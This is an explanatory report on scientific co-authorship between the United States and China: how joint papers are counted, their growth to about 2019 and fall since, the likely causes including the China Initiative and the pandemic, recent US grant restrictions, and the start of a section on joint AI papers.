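# US–China scientific co-authorship: its growth to 2019, its fall since, and the record in AI

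## How joint papers are counted, and their growth to 2019

The number of research papers that scientists in the United States and China wrote together rose for four decades, peaked around 2019 and then fell. How far it fell, and from which year, depends on the measure.

According to Wagner and Cai (2022), in *Changes in co-publication patterns*, the United States and China had the largest research partnership of any two countries before the pandemic. Most of the evidence on its size comes from bibliographic databases, which index papers with their authors, institutions and citations. The main ones are Web of Science, Scopus, Dimensions and OpenAlex. Counting papers misses collaborations that never produce one, but papers carry dates and addresses, so anyone with access to an index can count them year by year.

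### From addresses to joint papers

Databases of papers assign each author to a country by the institution the author lists. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the US government's statistical office for research, classes an article in *Publications Output* as international when its authors' institutions are in at least two countries. Other analysts follow much the same rule. A joint paper is therefore one that lists at least one US and one Chinese institution, though it may list institutions in other countries too. Xie and Freeman (2023), in *Creating and Connecting US and China Science*, found 42,260 joint papers in Scopus for 2018, and about 27% of them also had an address in a third country. Authors are not counted by citizenship, so a Chinese citizen at a laboratory in Boston counts as a US author, and a paper she writes with a former classmate in Wuhan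 is a joint paper.

When a paper has addresses in two countries, full counting credits each country with one whole paper. Fractional counting divides a single credit between them, usually by the share of authors, so a paper with three authors in Beijing and one in Chicago gives China 0.75 and the United States 0.25. For 2018, Xie and Freeman's full counts are 352,525 US papers and 368,370 Chinese ones, a Chinese lead of under 5%. Their fractional counts are 256,024 and 325,572, a lead of 27%. The lead is wider because US authors share more of their papers with people abroad, so the United States loses more when the credit is divided.

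Dividing a country's fractional count by its full count gives a rough measure of how much it works alone. The Nature Index, which tracks high-quality research, uses this ratio, and 100% would mean no foreign co-authors. Nature (2023) reported that China's ratio rose from 72% in 2015 to 82% in 2022, while the US ratio fell from 75% to 70%.

A raw count of joint papers tends to grow whenever science as a whole grows, so analysts usually divide it by something:

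Joint share of a country's output = joint papers ÷ that country's total papers

Collaboration intensity = joint papers ÷ average of the two countries' total papers

Each country has its own joint share, and the two can diverge. The numbers in the example below are invented, except for the 759,000. Scientific American's *China-U.S. Science Collaborations Are Declining, Slowing Key Research* (2024) gives that figure as China's output in Web of Science in 2023.

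| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Joint papers | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| US papers | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Chinese papers | 400,000 | 759,000 |
| Joint share of US output | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Joint share of Chinese output | 12.5% | 6.6% |
| Collaboration intensity | 12.5% | 8.6% |

In this example, intensity fell by almost a third, and the joint share of Chinese output by almost half, because Chinese scientists wrote more papers without American partners, not because any collaboration ended. The type of average also makes a small difference. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, uses the geometric average (the square root of the product of the two outputs), which gives less weight to the larger country. With the invented numbers, that would give 9.1%. ASPI also weights each joint paper, so a paper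 by one American and one Chinese author counts for more than one that also has three German authors.

Something like the invented case has happened in China's work with all its foreign partners combined. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, puts China's Scopus output at about 604,000 papers in 2018 and 1.31 million in 2025, of which 464,000 and 1.08 million had only domestic authors. That leaves about 140,000 international papers in 2018 and 230,000 in 2025, so their number rose while their share fell from 23% to 18%. Papers with US partners could still have fallen within that growing total, but the figures show that a falling share alone is weak evidence of withdrawal.

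### What can distort a count

Publication lag is the time between the start of a collaboration and the publication of its paper. Papers published in 2019 came from collaborations that began some years earlier, so a 2018 policy could hardly have had its full effect on them. Any comparison between a peak in joint papers and a political event has to allow for this lag.

After papers are published, the database takes time to index them, so the count for the latest year is too low at first. Wagner and Cai collected their figures for 2021 on 28 January 2022 and warned that the index would keep adding papers from that year for some months. The delay distorts shares of world output less than raw counts, provided the missing papers resemble those already indexed. A dip caused by the delay should also appear in joint papers between other pairs of countries. John Haupt of the University of Arizona gave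 Times Higher Education (2022) early Scopus figures showing a fall in US–China papers for 2021. He saw no such decline between either country and its other top partners.

Differences in coverage cause larger discrepancies. NCSES includes conference papers as well as journal articles, and its percentages imply about 58,500 joint papers in Scopus for 2022. Xie and Freeman counted only English-language journal articles in science fields and found 42,190 in the same database for the same year. Kitajima and Okamura (2023), in *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration*, used OpenAlex, which also includes preprints, books, theses and datasets. They excluded works for which it listed no country for any author. The definition of China also varies. Wagner and Cai used Web of Science figures that count Hong Kong separately from mainland China, so a paper from Shanghai and Hong Kong is international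 in their data, and one from Hong Kong and New York is not a joint paper with China.

A paper with a single author can also count as joint if that author holds posts in both countries and lists both addresses. If the author lists only one address on the next paper, it counts as purely Chinese or purely American. In *How international is international research collaboration*, Gok and Karaulova (2023) treat papers that are international only for this reason as a separate, "nonconventional" kind.

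From a sample of 4,000 joint papers, Xie and Freeman estimated that 21.5% of the joint papers of 2018, or roughly 9,100, had an author with addresses in both countries. If all these authors gave up one address, at most that many papers would stop being joint, and probably fewer, because many will have had other American and other Chinese authors. Scientific American cites an analysis of Scopus in which the number of researchers with both affiliations fell by more than 20% between 2019 and 2021. If those who dropped an address were typical of the group, a fall of a fifth could have removed at most about 4% of joint papers through changes of address alone. An effect of that size would matter in a year-to-year comparison but could not by itself produce a steep decline.

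### Growth from 1978 to the peak

Web of Science had 3 joint papers in 1978. The two governments signed an agreement on science and technology the following year. In *Recent Developments in China-U.S. Cooperation in Science*, Wagner, Bornmann and Leydesdorff (2014) counted 2,594 joint papers in 2000 and 20,371 in 2012, an increase of about 19% a year. Chinese and American scientists were first authors about equally often in 2000. By 2012 the first author was Chinese on 11,319 papers and American on 7,391, which suggests that the Chinese side was increasingly leading the work. Materials science remained prominent, while cell biology, neuroscience and nanoscience gained ground.

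The 1979 agreement probably did more to make collaboration possible than to fund it. A joint commission oversees the relationship but has no direct budget authority, and US research agencies mostly fund scientists through open competition, without money set aside for China. Wagner and colleagues compare this with Russia. In the 1990s the US government spent more than $300 million a year on civilian uses of Russian science and on ties with Russian researchers, yet Russia's share of US international papers fell from 3.9% in 1997 to 2.4% in 2012. China's share rose from 2.5% in 1986–1997 to 16.2% in 2012 without a programme on that scale. They conclude that the growth came from scientists pursuing their own interests. This explanation fits the United States better than China, whose government spent heavily on sending its scientists to the United States.

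Many of the scientists who wrote joint papers had lived in both countries. *The Role of Chinese-American Scientists in China-US Scientific Collaboration* (2014) counted 108 joint papers in nanotechnology in 2001 and 1,415 in 2010. Of the 83 US-based authors with ten or more of these papers, 69 were Chinese-American. Xie and Freeman found a similar pattern across the sciences in 2018. They used names to identify researchers in the United States who were probably born in mainland China, and publication records to identify researchers in China who had earlier published from a US address. At least one person from these two groups was an author on 78.5% of joint papers, compared with the 50.6% expected if authors were paired at random. Names are an imperfect guide to birthplace, but the gap is wide. It reflects a large movement of students to the United States, where about 363,000 Chinese students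 were enrolled in 2017/18, a third of all international students there.

Scientists who returned to China found growing funds for research there. According to official US figures cited by Wagner and colleagues, Chinese research spending grew 18% a year after inflation and made up 15% of the world total in 2011. The number of researchers in China rose from 695,000 in 2000 to 1.6 million in 2008. Chinese output also grew. In NCSES's *Publication Output by Geography and Scientific Field*, which uses fractional counts from Scopus, it rises from about 75,000 papers in 2002 to 609,000 in 2019, while US output rises from 322,000 to 443,000. Some of the growth occurred because the indexes added Chinese journals during these years.

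China's growing presence in international research may account for most of the rise in joint papers. NCSES publishes an index that divides China's share of US international papers by its share of all international papers worldwide. A value of 1.0 means the two countries write together as often as would be expected from their overall levels of international collaboration. The index was 0.84 in 2003 and 1.00 in 2022. Over nearly the same period, China's share of US international papers more than tripled. After accounting for China's much larger presence in international science, collaboration between the two countries increased only modestly.

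Through that presence, China overtook the United Kingdom, which was the leading US partner in 1996 with 13% of US international papers, according to an earlier edition of NCSES's *Publications Output*. The change appears in the later NCSES series, which gives figures every two years and uses full counting in Scopus.

| Year | US international papers with a Chinese co-author | With a UK co-author |
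|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 7.0% | 12.9% |
| 2006 | 8.7% | 12.7% |
| 2008 | 11.2% | 12.8% |
| 2010 | 14.1% | 12.7% |
| 2012 | 16.5% | 12.6% |
| 2014 | 19.7% | 13.0% |
| 2016 | 22.6% | 13.5% |
| 2018 | 25.6% | 13.4% |
| 2020 | 26.3% | 13.7% |

On these figures, China took the lead between 2008 and 2010. Wagner and colleagues date the change to 2011, while *Drop in China-USA International Collaboration* (Wagner and Cai, 2022) dates it to 2015. Differences in coverage may explain much of the disagreement. Using Web of Science, Wagner and colleagues calculated that about 11% of US international papers in 2012 had a co-author in China, well below the official 16.2%.

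Political resistance had begun by then. In April 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which barred NASA from spending its funds on bilateral work with China without specific authorisation. Wagner and colleagues doubted that such opposition would much affect cooperation between individual scientists. China's share of US international papers kept rising for the rest of the decade, which supports their view, though totals for all fields could hide a decline in space research.

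The year US–China co-authorship peaked depends on how it is measured. In Xie and Freeman's Scopus data, joint papers fell as a share of Chinese output after 2017 and as a share of US output after 2019, but there were more of them in 2020, about 47,000, than in 2018. Wagner and Cai's Web of Science figures put the peak in 2019, when joint papers made up 2.71% of the world's papers, and ASPI finds the same peak year for research on 74 critical technologies. The share of Chinese output fell early because Chinese output was growing faster than the number of joint papers. By NCSES's fractional counts, Chinese output passed US output in 2017 and grew by another 31% in the next two years. Since about that time, as Igor Martins and Sylvia Schwaag Serger note in Issues in Science and Technology's *An Age of Disentangled Research?* (2023), joint papers have made up a larger part of American science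 than of Chinese science.

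## The fall in joint papers after 2019

Scientists in the United States and China wrote nearly a fifth fewer papers together in 2024 than in 2017. The share of Chinese papers written jointly with American scientists fell by about half over roughly the same period, mostly because Chinese scientists were writing many more papers without American partners.

### First signs in 2021

Wagner and Cai were among the first to measure the fall. They used full counting and InCites, a Clarivate analytics tool that draws on Web of Science. US–China papers fell from 2.71% of the world's articles and reviews in 2019 to 2.36% in 2021, a relative fall of 13%. Papers by Chinese and European authors rose as a share of the world total between 2016 and 2021, though more slowly at the end. Papers by American and European authors fell less sharply, from 4.49% to 4.17% over those five years. The share of China's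 papers with US co-authors fell from 12% to 8%, while the share with European co-authors held steady.

The number of joint papers also fell, by 5% from 2020 to 2021, while the number of international papers in general rose 7%, according to a Japanese government analysis of Clarivate data. ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, took these figures from Nikkei Asia, which called the fall the first in 28 years in its headline. Slow indexing is unlikely to explain the gap, because it would have held down both numbers. Chik's *China and US lead the world on joint research output* reports that Elsevier, which runs Scopus, and an association of Pacific Rim universities also found a slight dip in 2021.

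By March 2023 the OECD was reporting a marked drop in US–China co-authorship from its 2019 peak. Research Professional News' *US-China research collaboration has dropped rapidly since 2019* notes that British co-authorship with China also fell in 2021, while the number of joint EU–China papers kept rising.

Averages over several years can hide the fall. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Recent Trends in China’s Collaborative Research with Developed Countries* (2026) cites a small rise in joint papers, from 55,279 for 2017–2019 to 56,159 for 2019–2021. These figures appear to be yearly averages. Both periods include 2019, and only one year of the later period is clearly after the peak. China's total number of papers with foreign co-authors grew much faster, from 124,222 to 143,264, so the share with a US author fell from 44.5% to 39.2%.

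### A smaller share of a larger output

Scientific American reported an analysis of InCites data for 2013–2023 by Springer Nature's team in China. In 2018, 26.6% of China's papers, or about 110,000, had a foreign co-author. By 2023 the share had fallen "by 7.2%" and China's output had reached 759,000 papers.

That wording is ambiguous, but the 7.2 must mean percentage points. A fall of 7.2 percentage points leaves a share of 19.4%, or about 147,000 papers, while a fall of 7.2% of the original share leaves 24.7%, or about 187,000. Times Higher Education's *Is China turning away from international research collaboration?* (2024) gives Clarivate's own count for 2023, which was 147,951 international papers out of 741,160, or 20%. Chinese scientists wrote about a third more papers with foreign colleagues in 2023 than in 2018, although the share of such papers fell by more than a quarter. The number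 of international papers declined in 2022, for the first time since at least 2013.

Papers with American authors accounted for most of the lost share. In the Springer Nature analysis, the joint share of Chinese output fell by 6.4 (presumably also percentage points) from its peak in 2017 to 2023, the largest decline for any country in the analysis. If the peak was close to the 12% that Wagner and Cai found for 2016, the share in 2023 would have been about 5.6%, or some 42,500 joint papers. On that rough estimate, about 29% of China's international papers in 2023 had American authors.

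The Nature Index shows a similar pattern in the natural-science journals it covers. China's ratio of fractional to full counts rose by ten percentage points between 2015 and 2022, against the trend among large scientific countries. Germany's ratio fell from 56% to 50% over the same years, and the US ratio also fell. In the journal *Analytical Chemistry*, China's ratio was 96% in 2022. However, the ratio covers all foreign partners, not just the US. It also rises when Chinese authors make up a larger share of the author list on an international paper, even if the number of such papers stays the same.

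### Counts up to 2024

China's collaboration with Western countries dipped between 2021 and 2022 and then rebounded. Clarivate's *Global research collaboration is changing* (2025) shows that China's papers with Germany, Australia and especially the United Kingdom had returned to their levels before 2021. Papers with Canada and the United States had not, and those with the United States had been falling since 2019. China's international papers as a whole were growing again, reaching more than 163,000 in 2024, about 15,000 more than Clarivate counted for 2023. They made up about 18.6% of China's output of 878,000 papers in 2024.

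The United States remains China's largest partner if each European country is counted separately. Over 2018–2022 the Japan Science and Technology Agency lists 263,615 papers by Chinese and US authors and 84,491 by Chinese and British authors. China's joint papers with the United States were 1.6 times as numerous as in the previous five years, compared with 2.3 times for Britain and 3.1 times for India. Clarivate found that China's links with the EU's 27 members combined are on track to surpass those with the United States, according to Knowledgespeak, a news service for the publishing industry.

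The number of joint papers has fallen, but the size of the fall is less certain. *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* (Simon and Wagner, 2025) reports, using Clarivate data, that joint papers fell by nearly 20% between 2017 and 2024. Over the same period, US papers with EU authors grew by 21%, those with Japanese authors barely changed, and those with Indian authors nearly doubled. If joint papers increased until 2019, as most other counts suggest, their fall from the peak was larger.

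Simon and Wagner also give figures credited to the US National Science Foundation, in which joint papers peaked at about 55,000 in 2017 and fell to about 45,000 in 2022. These are hard to reconcile with data published by NCSES, the foundation's own statistical office. NCSES percentages imply about 58,500 joint papers in 2022, and Axios' *The global web of science collaboration is expanding* (2023) dates the first decline in the NCSES data to 2020. Mosheim (2025), in *Will the US meltdown propel China into global scientific leadership?*, repeats the 2017 peak but credits the same source, so it is not independent support. Xie and Freeman's narrower Scopus counts fell by 10% between 2020 and 2022.

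Data from Digital Science, the company behind the Dimensions database, also show a fall. Times Higher Education reported in September 2024 that, on these figures, collaboration between the US and its main partners had levelled off in recent years, but collaboration with China had dropped significantly since 2021. Daniel Hook, the company's chief executive, expected the separation to continue at about the same rate. The article gives no yearly counts, so the size of this fall cannot be compared with the others.

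### Critical technologies

The steepest decline appears in research on technologies with military or strategic uses. In November 2025 ASPI published an analysis of more than 7 million Web of Science papers on 74 such technologies. US–China joint work peaked in 2019, and by 2024 collaboration intensity was falling back towards its 2005 level.

In its study, ASPI reported that US scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and in slightly more than a quarter at the time of writing. Kan and Meghjani of Bloomberg News described the American share as a quarter, "down from over half a decade ago", which could mean that it was over half ten years earlier, or only that it was higher more than five years earlier. The recent figure is close to the rough estimate of 29% for all fields in 2023, though ASPI's weighting of papers makes the two only roughly comparable.

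If intensity returned to its 2005 level, there would still be far more joint papers than in 2005. ASPI's dataset holds five times as many papers for 2024 as for 2005, and China's share of research output rose from 13% to nearly 40%, so Chinese output on these technologies grew about fifteenfold. Even if US output had not grown, the geometric average of the two countries' outputs would have risen almost fourfold, and joint papers would have had to rise as much to keep intensity constant.

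China's ties with some smaller partners strengthened over the same years. Pakistan, which had almost no joint research with China in 2005, was its seventh most intensive partner by 2019, largely through work on nanomaterials. Saudi Arabia rose from 46th place in 2005 to eighth in 2024 when EU countries are ranked separately.

### Differences between fields

Joint papers fell most clearly in the physical sciences. Wagner and Cai compared 2018 with 2021 and found the largest declines, as a share of the world's papers in each field, in materials science, microbiology and physics. The share rose only in space science, psychiatry and psychology, and the general social sciences. Martins and Schwaag Serger, in Issues in Science and Technology, also describe a steep drop in materials science. They found that joint papers in the social sciences and psychology were still increasing in number but had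 stopped growing as a share of all papers. Joint papers in the arts and humanities were increasing on both measures, from a low level.

The order of fields looks quite different for China's work with all foreign partners. Wagner found that the share of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author fell in every field between 2018 and 2022. It fell by only 2.7 percentage points in engineering, and materials science was also among the least affected fields. The share fell by 11.5 points in neuroscience and 17.3 points in psychology.

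These results are compatible. In materials science, Chinese researchers probably replaced many of their American co-authors with partners elsewhere, as the growth of nanomaterials research with Pakistan suggests. In psychology, they seem to have written more papers with Americans but many more without any foreign partner. The share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors had also been falling in the health fields for some time. According to the Japan Science and Technology Agency, it fell from 27.8% in 2009–2011 to 19% in 2019–2021 in clinical medicine, while in materials science it rose from 17.3% to 24.4%.

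Simon and Wagner looked at narrower topics in Scopus over a decade. Joint work on genetic associations and epidemiology grew by 78%, and work on seismic imaging by 42%. Work on wireless communication and neural-network applications fell by 54% each. Simon and Wagner interpret this pattern as a deliberate narrowing in strategically sensitive areas. Their results only partly fit that interpretation, since joint work on water treatment and urban transport also fell, by 46%. Some of these percentages may be based on few papers, which would make them volatile.

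### Why the peak years differ

The main results for all fields, and ASPI's for critical technologies, compare as follows.

| Source | Data and measure | Peak | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific American (Springer Nature) | InCites, joint share of Chinese output | 2017 | 6.4 points by 2023 |
| Wagner and Cai | Web of Science, joint papers as a share of world output | 2019 | From 2.71% to 2.36% by 2021 |
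| ETO (Japanese government analysis) | Clarivate data, number of joint papers | 2020 | 5% in 2021 |
| Simon and Wagner | Clarivate data, number of joint papers | 2017 or 2018 | Nearly 20% from 2017 to 2024 |
| Clarivate | Web of Science, number of joint papers | 2019 | Not recovered by 2024 |
| ASPI | Web of Science, 74 technologies, weighted joint work | 2019 | Intensity near its 2005 level by 2024 |

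Much of the disagreement about when joint papers peaked comes from measuring them against different totals. Chinese output was growing faster than world output, so joint papers peaked as a share of Chinese output in 2017 and as a share of world output in 2019. In the Japanese analysis, the number of joint papers kept rising until 2020.

Measures of preference can start to fall even earlier. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate how strongly countries tend to work with each other. For the United States and China, this tendency was already close to zero, and it has weakened since 2015, when the number of joint papers was still growing quickly.

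Counts of joint papers peak in different years depending on the source, and denominators cannot explain this. Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in coverage, such as whether Hong Kong counts as part of China. Papers added to an index later can also move the peak by a year when the counts for 2019 and 2020 are close. The 2017 peak that Simon and Wagner attribute to the National Science Foundation is harder to explain this way, because both the foundation's published data and Xie and Freeman's counts from the same database show a later decline.

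## What caused the fall, and the restrictions that followed

US investigations, and the mistrust around them, are the most likely reason the number of joint papers fell, and the pandemic probably deepened the fall for a few years. Joint papers also dropped as a share of Chinese output, mostly because that output grew. No study has measured how much each cause contributed, so the evidence for each comes from comparisons between countries, years and groups of scientists.

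### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to stop economic espionage linked to China. As Wagner and Cai note, the department reported that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. The US government had opened a trade investigation into the theft of American intellectual property a year earlier, and in 2018 it also tightened visa checks on Chinese students and visiting scholars.

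Most of the academic cases were about disclosure. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the China Initiative mainly targeted US-based scientists of Chinese origin, most commonly alleging that they had left ties to Chinese institutions off federal grant applications. Many of these applications had gone to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, which began its own inquiries into undisclosed foreign ties in 2018.

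By early 2022 the government had openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and brought criminal charges against about two dozen. One of those charged was Gang Chen, a former head of mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After his arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later. The Justice Department stopped using the name "China Initiative" in February 2022, though Xie and colleagues say its work continued.

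Even if all 150 scientists had stopped working with China, the loss would have been tiny compared with the tens of thousands of joint papers published each year. If the investigations caused much of the fall, they did so by changing the behaviour of scientists who were not under investigation.

### Politics or the pandemic

Wagner and Cai conclude that political tension did more than the pandemic to reduce joint work, partly because they date the start of the drop to 2019, before the virus spread. Their figures only partly support that date. Joint papers rose as a share of the world's international papers until 2019 and first fell in 2020, when the sharp decline also began in most fields. Only the joint share of US output began to fall earlier, around 2019.

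Publication lag makes the dates harder to interpret. If a project takes two years to reach print, the effects of the Initiative, launched in late 2018, would appear from about the end of 2020, and those of the first lockdowns from about 2022. On that assumption, the fall in 2021 fits the Initiative better than the pandemic, and a fall in 2019 would be too early for either. But the lag varies. Lockdowns could delay a paper that was almost finished, and a nervous author could drop a second affiliation just before submitting a paper.

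Research on COVID-19 also affected the counts. US and Chinese scientists wrote more papers together in the first months of the outbreak, but China's participation in international papers on the disease later declined. A temporary rise in 2020 would make the drop in 2021 look steeper than the underlying trend.

The comparison with Europe is more persuasive. Chinese scientists faced lockdowns and travel bans whether their partners were in Europe or the United States, yet papers co-authored by Chinese and European scientists kept growing as a share of world output through 2021, although more slowly.

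This comparison is not conclusive, because the halt to travel may have hurt US–China collaboration more than collaboration with Europe. People who had lived in both countries wrote most US–China papers, and in 2020 visas for Chinese students fell to about a tenth of their pre-pandemic level. But politics caused some of the lost movement, since the extra visa checks date from 2018 and US universities were already reporting fewer Chinese students in 2019.

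Wagner and Cai also proposed a test that required later data. If travel limits had caused the fall, collaboration should recover once governments lifted them, whereas political tension would have longer-lasting effects. By 2024, on Clarivate's counts, China's papers with Britain, Germany and Australia had returned to their earlier levels, but those with the United States had not. China's border controls, which lasted until January 2023, applied to all four countries, so the pandemic alone cannot explain why collaboration with the United States did not recover when the others did. The pandemic may still have had a lasting effect, because a student who never reached an American laboratory in 2020 would also have missed years of writing papers with colleagues there.

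### Fear among scientists in the United States

Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities. They found that 65% worried about collaborating with China, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Of the 445 people who intended to avoid applying, 84% cited fear of liability for mistakes on forms, and 66% cited concern that their work with Chinese colleagues would bring them under suspicion.

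These percentages are probably too high for Chinese-origin scientists in general. Xie and colleagues ran the survey online for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's arrest, and had no national list from which to draw a random sample. They warn that the selection of respondents and respondents' wish to give an expected answer could both exaggerate the Initiative's effects. Two similar surveys gave broadly consistent results, but they could share the same biases.

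The Initiative was only one source of fear. When asked why they felt unsafe, 67% of respondents chose government investigations and 65% chose anti-Asian hatred and violence. The survey supports fear as a plausible cause of the fall, but it recorded feelings and intentions at one moment and does not show how many collaborations ended.

### Lost grants and changed topics

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, measured what happened to scientists' funding. Using the Dimensions database, they identified 13,104 US-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues in 2009–2013, had published at least three papers in 2014–2018, and had led or co-led a grant. The comparison group came from 52,059 scientists whose foreign co-authors were all from countries other than China. Matching scientists with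 similar earlier records left 6,926 with Chinese co-authors and 13,685 without.

They then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period:

Effect = (change for scientists with Chinese co-authors) − (change for the comparison group)

After tensions rose, annual US federal funding fell by an estimated 17.5% relative to the comparison group (−0.193 on a natural-log scale). Funding from all US sources fell by 17.1%. Total funding fell by 10.8%, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Federal funding fell more than total funding, as one would expect if federal investigations were responsible.

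The method removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, including the general disruption of the pandemic, but not the effect of shocks that fell mainly on work with China, such as China's longer border closure. It also cannot distinguish applications that were rejected from those that scientists were too afraid to submit.

The true loss could be larger than 17.5%. Asian scientists without Chinese co-authors changed their research topics about as much as those who had them, which suggests that fear also affected part of the comparison group. If those scientists lost grants because of it, the gap between the groups understates the loss.

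The changes of topic suggest one way lost funding could lead to fewer joint papers. Li and colleagues measured these changes by comparing the journals that scientists cited in new papers with those they had cited in earlier ones. Scientists with Chinese co-authors moved further from their old topics after 2019, often before they had won any new grant. Those who moved had no significant loss of federal funding compared with similar scientists in the other group, while those who stayed lost more. Scientists who change topics may well stop working with Chinese partners on the old ones, even if nobody has told them to.

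Moving did not help everyone. In fields such as nanotechnology and high-energy physics, it was associated with even larger losses of funding. It also did not significantly protect Asian scientists or early-career scientists.

Some scientists stopped publishing. By the end of 2021, 92% of those with Chinese co-authors were still active, compared with 95% of the others. Before 2019, the two groups had left research at similar rates. If the extra departures removed a proportional number of joint papers, the loss would be about 3%, compared with the fall of nearly a fifth between 2017 and 2024. Most of the decline must therefore have come from people who kept publishing but wrote less with co-authors in the other country.

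### China's own growth

After 2018, the number of Chinese papers without foreign partners grew much faster than the number with them. That alone lowers the share of Chinese papers that have foreign partners.

By a rough calculation, most of the fall in joint papers' share of Chinese output comes from growth in China's total. Springer Nature's figures imply that China published about 414,000 papers in 2018, and Clarivate counted 878,000 in 2024. That growth alone would have cut the share by 53%. Including the fall of a fifth in joint papers brings the drop to 62%. The calculation is rough because the period for the joint papers starts a year earlier.

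That arithmetic cannot explain why the number of joint papers fell. It also cannot explain why their share of US output fell, because Chinese papers without American authors do not count toward the US total. All else equal, a larger Chinese research system should give Americans more potential partners.

China's growth could still have reduced the number indirectly. As Chinese laboratories improved, their scientists may have needed American equipment, money or expertise less. But the same improvement should have reduced their need for British and German partners too, and joint papers with those countries recovered. Reduced need explains the fall better if it applied mainly to the United States, where so many Chinese scientists had trained.

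Scientists who moved back to China contributed to its growth. The Initiative may have sent more of them home, but the number returning was already rising before it began. Xie and colleagues traced these moves through the addresses on more than 2.3 million papers. By 2018, the yearly number of returning junior scientists was four to five times its 2005–2010 level, and the number of experienced scientists was three to four times its level in that period. By 2021, both groups had reached five to six times their 2005–2010 levels in most fields.

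The effect of these returns on joint papers is unclear. A scientist who moves back may keep writing with former American colleagues, and joint papers increased throughout the earlier rise in returns. The returnees were also few compared with the Chinese-origin scientists who stayed.

The Chinese government's plan for 2021–2025 supports international scientific collaboration and leaves the details to ministries, universities and companies. Wagner and Cai nevertheless report that universities in both countries had tightened restrictions on joint work. They also suggest that China's policy of civil-military fusion, which links civilian research to the armed forces, may have made Americans warier of collaborating.

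### Restrictions since 2024

In December 2024 the two governments renewed their 1979 science agreement but narrowed it to basic research, excluding critical and emerging technologies. The renewal and the proposals that followed in 2026 came too late to have caused the fall recorded up to 2024, but they could still affect papers published later in the decade.

On 29 May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed new rules for all federal grants. The rules would stop recipients from spending federal money on any bilateral or multilateral work that involves a covered country or organisation (Federal Register, 2026). Covered countries are those that US law designates as foreign adversaries. China is one of them, although the section on collaboration does not name it. Covered organisations are those that such a country owns or controls, so Chinese public universities would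 probably count.

The ban would also cover travel and indirect costs, the part of a grant that helps pay for buildings and administration. Scientists could still collaborate using money from other sources, though a university might find it hard to prove that no federal money had supported the work. Agency heads could exempt activities that posed no security risk and served the national interest.

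OMB presents the rule as an extension of the Wolf Amendment, which has restricted NASA's work with China since 2011. Zhang (2026), in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*, finds little resemblance between the two. She also describes a bill introduced in May 2026 by Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The bill would go further than the rule in one respect, by also restricting what grant holders do with money from other sources.

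| Measure | What it restricts | Partners covered |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf Amendment, 2011 | Spending by NASA and the White House science office | China and Chinese-owned companies, in bilateral work |
| Moolenaar bill, May 2026 | All work by researchers while they hold a federal grant | Organisations on US restricted lists |
| OMB rule, proposed May 2026 | Use of money from any federal grant | Covered countries and organisations, in bilateral or multilateral work |

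The word "multilateral" matters most for large projects. Stand Up for Science, an advocacy group, argues that the presence of one Chinese researcher in an international consortium could force its federally funded American members to leave. Cole Donovan, the group's policy director and a former White House science official, expects universities to limit their foreign work and ask for exceptions only when they must. That would repeat the caution Xie and colleagues found among individuals, on a larger scale.

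Physicists were among those who objected. David Miller of the University of Chicago, who took part in the discovery of the Higgs boson, warned in a public comment that such experiments would go on without American leadership. By late July the proposal had drawn nearly 500,000 comments, according to *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (Song, 2026).

Congress then used a temporary spending law to bar OMB from issuing the rule, or anything substantially similar, until 11 December 2026. Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and that President Trump signed it on 2 September.

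*Protecting Research in the Final Stretch of 2026* (Ngun, 2026) reports that, despite the pause, several agencies have added parts of the proposal, including new limits on international collaboration, to their own policies and award terms. The National Science Foundation also drafted grant guidance to match OMB's plan. According to a summary by EDGI, a group that monitors environmental data and policy, the draft would have banned collaboration with listed organisations outright, replacing the foundation's existing system for evaluating such partnerships.

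*NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reports that the foundation retreated in November, at least for now. According to the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS), the foundation removed the provisions that rested solely on OMB's proposal. The ban on listed organisations may have survived if the foundation had another legal basis for it.

As of 6 December, the pause on OMB's rule had five days left. *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, an appeal for letters to lawmakers, reports that none of the proposed funding bills would extend the pause. Unless Congress adds an extension, OMB will be free to issue the rule once the pause expires.

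## Joint papers in AI, and what their decline would cost

Joint papers seem to have held up better in AI than in science as a whole. The number of joint AI papers was still rising slightly in 2021, when the number across all fields fell. But AI research was growing much faster, so joint papers made up a shrinking share of it. Evidence for the years since 2021 is limited.

### The dispute over 2021

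The 2022 edition of Stanford University's yearly AI Index counted about 9,660 joint AI papers for 2021. Feng's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war* reports that this was down from more than 10,000 in 2020. *China and the United States* (2022), a summary by Stanford HAI, which publishes the index, puts the peak in 2019. The index's 2023 edition instead reported growth of 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, a figure cited in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026). ETO found growth of about 3%.

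These measurements are not independent, because ETO belongs to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which also supplied the publication data for both editions of the AI Index. They most likely disagree because CSET's data changed between the first count and the later ones.

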